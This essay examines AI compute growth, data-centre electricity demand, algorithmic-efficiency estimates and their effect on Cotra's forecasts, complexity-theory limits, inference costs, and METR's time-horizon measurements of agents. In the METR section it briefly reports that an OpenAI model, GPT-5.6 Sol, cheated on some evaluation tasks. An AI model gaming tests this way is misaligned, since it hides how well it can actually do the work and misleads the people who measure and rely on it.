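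Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that efficiency gains no longer offset growing demand for computation. Demand for earlier services such as video levelled off because people have only so many hours to watch. Reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer, so developers can use any gain in efficiency to run more computation. Wiesner and colleagues overstate the case when they call this demand virtually unbounded, since somebody has to pay for the computation, but they are right that there is no obvious point at which users will have had enough.

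Data centres' electricity use did rise. The IEA reports that it grew 17 per cent in 2025, to 485 TWh, and that use at AI-focused sites grew 50 per cent. It expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, some 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, still only about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity.

Data center electricity use in the United States began rising well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have had much effect on it. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* reports a rise from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, based on a Berkeley Lab study. That study forecast between 325 and 580 TWh for 2028. An update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), put use in 2024 at 192 TWh,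 at the low end of what the laboratory had expected. Companies had bought fewer GPUs than earlier data suggested, and the update also revised the assumed power use of servers that run AI models.

Smith and colleagues forecast 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8 per cent of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the same year was about 430 TWh. Some of the uncertainty comes from simple facts that nobody outside the companies knows well. If chips running AI models are busy 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, and draw 30 per cent of their rated power when idle instead of 20, the forecast rises by a fifth. Forecasters have better measurements than Huber and Mills did, but they still multiply devices by watts and hours, and their estimates of the hours can be wrong.

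### Waiting for the grid

Many power engineers would doubt that the grid can grow this fast, because a developer can build a data centre sooner than a utility can supply it with power. Equipment lead times look discouraging. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 report, gives lead times for transformers, turbines and memory, and Epoch AI estimates how long a very large data centre takes to build.

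| What a developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory for the chips | 1–2 years |
| A data centre of a gigawatt or more | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |

Some developers have moved much faster. Wiesner and colleagues cite xAI's claim that it built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days and then doubled it to 200,000 GPUs within weeks. But at perhaps 1,400 watts per GPU, including servers and cooling, even the doubled cluster needed only about 0.28 gigawatts. So Epoch AI's two-year figure is a better guide for the largest sites, though it is little help in judging projects still waiting for a connection.

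xAI reportedly avoided the wait by running the site mainly on gas turbines, many of them believed to lack full permits, and local residents protested about the pollution. Engineers call this kind of supply "behind the meter", because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter. A study by the research firm Cleanview, cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, found that a third of planned US data centres would have it, mostly from gas.

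On-site power is expensive. A grid can draw on other plants when one fails, but an isolated site needs its own backup generators. AI servers can also change their power draw by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth the load. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more gas capacity than the site needs.

Developers pay high prices for electricity because idle chips cost them more. At 1,400 watts, an H100 uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $1,500 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself cost about $30,000 in 2023, and if it lasts five years, a year spent waiting for a grid connection wastes about $6,000 of its value. A developer could pay several times the normal price for electricity and still lose less money than by waiting.

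That calculation doesn't guarantee that developers can get turbines, however. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for large projects. Developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but only 5.6 were under construction. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts to power data centres by 2030.

Some regions have delayed many data centres at once. The IEA reports long queues for grid connections and says that several jurisdictions have paused approvals of new data centres while grid operators work through the backlog. Singapore paused approvals from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the utility Dominion Energy warned developers in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, that some new sites would have to wait years for transmission lines. The delays in Singapore and Virginia began before the AI boom, and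 builders could often go elsewhere.

By 2026, then, the grid was slowing growth but not stopping it. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its forecast for 2030 close to the one from a year earlier, despite the surge in investment, because equipment shortages have made faster growth less likely. Power is only one of these shortages. Smith and colleagues' market analysts thought the supply of silicon was limiting sales of AI chips, and the IEA expects memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. If chips are the main constraint, more power plants would not speed up the build-out much.

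That could change before 2030. Smith and colleagues base their forecast on expected chip sales and assume that there will be power for every chip. They estimate that US data centres would need 148 gigawatts of grid connections by then, an increase of about 17 gigawatts a year. But data centres use on average only about half of the capacity they reserve, partly because they keep so much spare for faults and maintenance. If operators used more of it, they could add chips without waiting for as many new connections.

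## How much room was left to make the algorithms more efficient?

Chips, networks and power supplies limit how many operations a developer can run, but better algorithms can get more performance from the same number of operations. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.

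### Retraining AlexNet's successors

Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown, made the best-known early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They calculated how much training computation later systems needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that named the right object 79.1 per cent of the time when given five guesses per photograph. To do this, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training data and the number of passes through that data.

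EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the seven years between the two models, efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grew 68 per cent a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most of the researchers who discussed the result with Hernandez and Brown found it surprisingly high.

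The number depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task matters even more. In machine translation, the computation needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, or almost fourfold a year.

The method also leaves out the advances that first made an ability possible. Hernandez and Brown thought that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo did. Nobody ran that experiment, so the saving was never measured. They thought 44-fold was probably an underestimate of progress in image recognition because it omits gains of this kind.

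They also multiplied efficiency by training compute to get what they called effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, efficiency grew 25-fold and training compute, as OpenAI had reported, grew 300,000-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the same idea to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so she made several estimates, which she called anchors, based on biology. One started from the computation in a human brain, and another from the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

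Cotra then forecast how much developers would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required. From these she estimated when developers could afford the training run, with a median in the early 2050s.

Tom Davidson published a successor model in 2023 that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. In 2025 John Crox wrote a report card comparing the model's assumptions with data and projections from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander discussed it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026 and applied it to Cotra's forecast too. Both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation, though they left out the growing length of training runs. They had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30 per cent a year, but the real figure, according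 to the report card, was 200 per cent.

A gap like that compounds quickly. The five-year columns below extend the annual rates, and the forecast for training compute follows from the other two rows.

| | Forecast, per year | Report card, per year | Forecast, after five years | Report card, after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 160× | 600× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 3.7× | 240× |
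| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 600× | 140,000× |

After five years the forecast for effective compute was too low by a factor of about 230. Algorithms account for a factor of 65, and training compute for less than four. At the forecast rate, developers would have needed more than nine years to get as far as they did in five. (Epoch AI's figure for the growth of the largest language models' training compute is higher still, at fivefold a year, so the forecast for compute may have been worse than the report card suggests.)

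Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown. She suspected that their rate was too fast for her purpose, because many researchers had been working directly on image recognition, a narrow task with a clear score, and nobody could work as directly on transformative AI. She therefore assumed slower growth of 30 per cent a year, which means doubling about every 32 months instead of every 16.

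The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. This adjustment caused the smaller part of the error. If Cotra had used 68 per cent a year unchanged, she would have forecast a 13-fold gain over five years, still 18 times too low. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. AlexNet's score was remarkable for 2012 but later became easy to reach, and researchers have since found that efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do.

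### Was one number to blame?

Alexander thinks a good model failed because of one bad estimate. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030. Some earlier critics had spotted the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned in passing its reliance on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that she had used single values where she should have used ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

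Others judge the model more harshly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had argued that the whole method was unsound, because the anchors had no reliable connection to what building such an AI would take and because a new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. Critics of Alexander's essay say that reasoning models, which developers introduced in 2024, were such an approach. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from computing for longer before answering, which Cotra's model did not include.

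Alexander considers reasoning models too small a change to count as the break Yudkowsky predicted. Some of Cotra's other defenders add that letting a model compute for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. The dispute is partly about terminology. When reasoning makes a model more capable for the same training compute, the improvement is usually measured as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who had assumed faster algorithmic progress would have predicted the effect about right without foreseeing its cause.

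The critics have a better case against the anchors. Nematode worms account for almost all the computation in the evolution estimate, and their relevance to training an AI is unclear. Averaging several guesses helps only if the method that produced them is sound. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor, with tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. Fast growth also means that mistakes about the requirement shift the date less. If the true requirement were 1,000 times higher, the date would be about five years later at the forecast growth rate and about three years later at the report card's.

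Neither side can use the corrected date of 2030 to settle the matter. Alexander notes that the date matches current expectations, but that shows only that the corrected model's output is in line with other forecasts.

### How fast efficiency has improved since

More recent estimates are well above Cotra's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold by tracking prices and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

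Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the rate across many abilities at once. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones get almost everything right. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Next, they related capability to training compute F:

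C = k log F + b

The constant k reflects how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family had the same training recipe but differed in compute, so better algorithms could not explain differences in their capability. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

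This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold. The first two Llama families give estimates of fivefold and fourfold. Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, but Ho and colleagues trust that result least. Three to six times a year seems a fair summary of the evidence. Cotra's 1.3 is inside the widest interval but far below every central estimate.

Much higher figures usually describe how fast the cost of catching up with an existing model falls. In the discussion of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant accepted that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score might fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the progress in algorithms. For example, later developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the cost of training the large model then isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded such models for this reason.

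Some improvements also work better at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an example with made-up numbers, in which dividing a model into experts saves almost nothing in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times more efficient. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/600,000 of what GPT-3 took, so gains of this kind would have been hard to find at AlexNet's scale.

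Scale also makes it hard to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tried the new algorithms at the old scale, it might have found a gain of only 2.5 times. The extra gain comes from better algorithms, but the company would not have seen it without more compute.

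### Anthropic's training runs

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the strongest recent claim for the importance of algorithms in his post of 4 December 2026, which also gave the compute figures already mentioned. He thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. AI safety laws in California and New York start to cover models at that threshold.

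Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training. It stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The Sonnet models improved while their loss stayed the same, scoring 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which comes after the main stage, can therefore add a lot of capability that the loss does not measure.

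The two measures can also diverge in the opposite direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before. Improvement in the measured capabilities of OpenAI's models had not sped up nearly as much. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on which measure researchers hold fixed.

Outsiders can't fully check Kaplan's claim, because they still have to guess how much compute each model took. backslashN points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the compute to a later stage. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since could match it with about a third as much. Anthropic may also be unusually efficient. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)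 reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

### Were the advocates of efficiency right?

Thompson and colleagues and CSET's researchers expected progress to depend increasingly on efficiency. They were right, and more so by 2026 than when they wrote. If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute contributed about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead grew at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, it contributed slightly more than half.

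But they thought developers could no longer afford more compute, so progress would have to come from efficiency. Anthropic's spending on compute has instead grown about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million to $210 million, or about 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute between July and September 2026.

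Serving customers takes up some of the rest. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find the better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company quadruples its research compute and keeps the same amount of labour, progress becomes about 1.9 times faster. The exponents behind this estimate are assumptions, but researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests need chips. A company that could no longer buy more compute would probably find efficiency gains more slowly too. Cheap training runs are therefore weak evidence that AI could have advanced as fast without the spending on compute.

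None of these measurements shows efficiency approaching a limit, though the trend could look steady even when a limit was near. Thompson and colleagues' theoretical bound concerns how steeply the required compute rises as performance improves, so researchers could still reduce the compute needed at every level of performance.

### The argument from complexity theory

Some people have looked for a firmer limit in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a puzzle has n switches, each on or off, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. That takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. The argument is that if many important problems are like this, even a very capable AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can, so its advantage over us would be small.

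Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, rejected this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay begun in 2014. His objections don't depend on the hard problems turning out to be easy. Complexity results usually describe the worst case, while the problems people care about are often much easier, and a nearly perfect answer may be good enough. The results also ignore constant factors, so two programs with the same growth rate can differ a thousandfold in speed. A slightly better solution can also matter a lot if it wins a contest or if the advantage compounds.

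Progress in scheduling and planning software supports him. Much of this software relies on mixed-integer programming, which is very hard in the worst case, as far as anyone knows. Yet Hernandez and Brown cite a test of 1,892 real problems in which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware, a gain of roughly 700,000-fold. The head of a company that sells such software ran the test, but he capped the time allowed per problem, which made the early programs look better than they were.

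### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Mathematicians have proved some limits on how efficient algorithms can be. Any program that sorts n items only by comparing them in pairs needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. The limit doesn't apply to a program that sorts whole numbers by their digits.

Many of the best-known limits on how fast algorithms could be were only conjectures. Researchers had searched for faster algorithms for decades without success, assumed that none existed, and proved other results on that assumption. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of these conjectures within weeks.

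| Problem | Steps thought necessary | Steps in the new result |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT: can n true-or-false variables satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them? | exponential in n | less than exponential, written 2^o(n) |
| 3SUM: do any three of n numbers add up to zero? | about n² | about n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths: how far apart are every two of n points in a network? | about n³ | about n^2.9995 |
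| Fourier transform: which frequencies make up a signal of n samples? | about n log n | about n√(log n) |

The result in the first row refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore also a stronger version of it. OpenAI released its refutation with a computer-checked proof on 26 October, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Anthropic model also produced the proof behind the second and third rows. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened that proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* the same month.

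OpenAI's first improvement to the Fourier transform, in October, was very slight. The table includes its November result, which Andreas Maier discussed in December in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* OpenAI also proved that no algorithm can do better in a standard model of computation that allows only certain simple operations. This proved limit replaces the conjectured one.

P versus NP is still open. An algorithm for 3-SAT can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to use.

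### How much faster in practice?

The new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths save almost no work. With a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, and a more complicated method could easily cancel that saving by making each step slower. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For shortest paths among a million points, the saving is about 0.7 per cent.

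For 3-SAT, the refutation might not help with any problem small enough to solve. The best guarantee known before 2026 was about 1.31ⁿ steps for a problem with n variables. An algorithm that took 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps, to take an invented example, would refute the hypothesis but beat the old guarantee only above roughly 50 million variables. At that size, neither algorithm would finish on a worst-case problem. Existing programs already solve many industrial problems with millions of variables, because those problems are far from the worst case.

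The Fourier transform looks more promising in theory. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would be about 4.5 times faster if its constant factor were no larger than the old one's. That assumption is generous, and the estimate excludes the time spent moving data, which often limits real Fourier transforms, as it does AI chips.

None of these problems is a large part of training a language model, which consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but one consequence does concern language models directly. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that this quadratic growth was unavoidable unless the stronger version of the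 Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. That hypothesis is false, so their theorem, though still correct, no longer rules out a faster method. Someone would still have to find one that is faster on texts of realistic length.

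## Did cost and unreliability keep AI from being widely deployed?

A faster form of attention would mainly make models cheaper to run. In early 2023, many people thought running costs would keep AI out of everyday products, and others thought AI made too many mistakes to be useful.

### Ten times a keyword search

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, John Hennessy told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. Hennessy chaired Google's parent company, Alphabet, and had shared a Turing Award for his work on processor design. The Japan Times (2023), which carried the interview, also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ChatGPT's computing costs "eye-watering", at a couple of cents or more per conversation. Morgan Stanley estimated that an ordinary Google search cost about a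 fifth of a cent, so Hennessy's ratio implies about two cents per exchange, which roughly agrees with Altman's figure.

In the version published by VOA, Hennessy added that fine-tuning would help reduce the expense quickly. A week later OpenAI announced that it had cut ChatGPT's running costs by 90 per cent since December. If a conversation had cost two cents before the cut, it now cost about 0.2 cents, roughly the same as a search.

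Google could have afforded the higher cost anyway. Morgan Stanley estimated that answering half of all searches with AI would add about $6 billion a year to Google's expenses, when Alphabet's annual profit was about $60 billion. Google put AI-written summaries above its US search results in May 2024, and a year later more than 1.5 billion people a month saw them.

### How operators cut the cost

The largest saving comes from batching, which means processing many people's requests together. Suppose an operator runs a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters on two H100s, rented for $2.50 an hour each. The chips have to read 140 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token, which takes them about 21 thousandths of a second. If they serve one person at a time, they produce about 170,000 tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost almost $30. If they serve 100 people at once, each reading of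 the parameters produces 100 tokens, and a million tokens cost about 30 cents. (This ignores the time the chips spend reading the conversations themselves.)

Storing each parameter in fewer bits, known as quantisation, also reduces the amount of data the chips have to read. Caching stores some intermediate results for every token the model has processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation to produce the next one. Providers can also keep these results between requests, and some charge only about a tenth of the normal price for input the model has already processed.

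### Why inputs grew so long

Engineers had a better reason to expect a ceiling because of attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and so takes four times as much work when a text is twice as long. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan opened their 2020 paper on Longformer, a model whose attention requires less computation, by stating that this quadratic growth left ordinary Transformers unable to process long texts. GPT-3, released the same year, accepted only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words.

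But attention is only part of the work. Let d be the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. In a standard layer, everything except the comparisons takes about 24d² operations per token, however long the text is. Each comparison takes about 4d operations, and in a text of n tokens the average token has n/2 earlier ones. The comparisons therefore take 2nd operations per token, and their cost relative to everything else is

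2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

GPT-3's width was 12,288, so with ordinary attention, comparing tokens would take as much computation as the rest of the model only at about 150,000 tokens. Memory runs out much sooner, because the cache grows with every token and an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

| Length of text in tokens | Comparisons relative to all other work, at GPT-3's width | Cache in GPT-3's design | Cache in Llama 3.1 405B |
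|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.01 | 10 GB | 1 GB |
| 32,000 | 0.2 | 150 GB | 17 GB |
| 150,000 | 1.0 | 710 GB | 77 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8 | 4,700 GB | 520 GB |

Attention runs through many parallel units called heads. Llama's cache is smaller because in Llama 3.1 405B groups of 16 heads share one set of stored results, while in GPT-3 each head stores its own.

Better kernels also helped. Older ones wrote the whole table of comparisons between tokens to memory and read it back, and for 32,000 tokens that table has about a billion entries. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which works through the table in small blocks and discards each block after use. It still made every comparison and gave the same answer, but it used far less memory and ran two to four times faster.

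Google offered inputs of a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, almost 500 times GPT-3's limit. The people who worried that computation would grow quadratically with input length had the mathematics right, and very long inputs are still expensive, but they were wrong about the length at which this growth would start to matter.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

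These figures are for a fixed level of quality. The best models did not get cheaper in the same way. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic charged $75 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

People also began to give models much longer jobs. At $20 per million tokens, a 500-token answer cost one cent. Suppose tokens now cost $1 per million and an agent takes 200 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its record of the job. The agent rereads the whole record at every step, so it processes about 20 million tokens and the job costs about $20. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for cached input, the job costs about $2.20. That is still 220 times the cost of the answer, even though each token is 20 times cheaper.

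Customers have been willing to pay for such jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, 62 per cent more than in September. At the 90th percentile it would have cost $23,000. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower, and some of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

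Use outside the company is also growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models in December as seven months earlier. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high demand for its products, but its figures are consistent with the growth in Anthropic's revenue and the rising price of renting GPUs.

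### Ninety-nine per cent per step

The best-known argument that AI would be too unreliable for long jobs comes from reliability engineering. If a machine works only when all of its parts work, its reliability is the product of theirs. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish a 100-step job 37 per cent of the time and a 500-step job less than 1 per cent of the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that models that write one token after another were doomed.

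Early agents had trouble with long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that they often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but recovery can greatly raise the success rate. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but detects and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected error. It then completes a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. Agents have many chances to recover when programming, because failed tests reveal mistakes.

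The formula also implies that reliability can improve quickly. If 1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, an agent has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. If 0.1 per cent do, it has the same chance of finishing about 690. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job the agent can handle. People who used the argument to predict a permanent limit assumed that the error rate would stay about the same.

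### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures this with time horizons. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent has an even chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent takes, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

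*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, tested 12 models on 170 tasks and found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. METR updated its results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

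That was faster than even some close observers expected. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

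The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts: about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 if they were left out, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR endorsed none of these numbers. The November update added longer tasks, but for most of them, the time a person would need is an estimate.

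*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. It also found that a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

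### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

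2^(−t/T)

This is the compounding-error argument applied to each minute of a task instead of each step. It implies that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

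Doubling the length of a task should also square the success rate. OpenAI's report provides a rough test of this because it estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. The table uses the model to predict the second figure in each row from the first. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Known result | What the model has to predict | Prediction | Measured |
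|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: 50% success at 137 minutes | Length of task at 80% success | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents, March 2026: 23% success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 5% | 13% |
| OpenAI's agents, October 2026: 46% success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 21% | 35% |

Agents fail on short tasks and succeed on long ones more often than the model predicts. We should expect this if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, because agents fail the hard ones early and can do most of those that remain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has more direct evidence. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had been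 an independent coin toss, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have given the same result six times.

Ord's model is therefore a reasonable first guess at an agent's average reliability, but a poor guide to its reliability on any particular job. A user who learns which jobs an agent can do will get much better reliability than the average. Retrying a failed job helps less than the simple calculation implies, because an agent that fails a job once will often fail it again.

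### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, but most jobs are messier. METR (2025) had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on issues from real open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but when people reviewed a sample of its work, none was ready to use as it stood.

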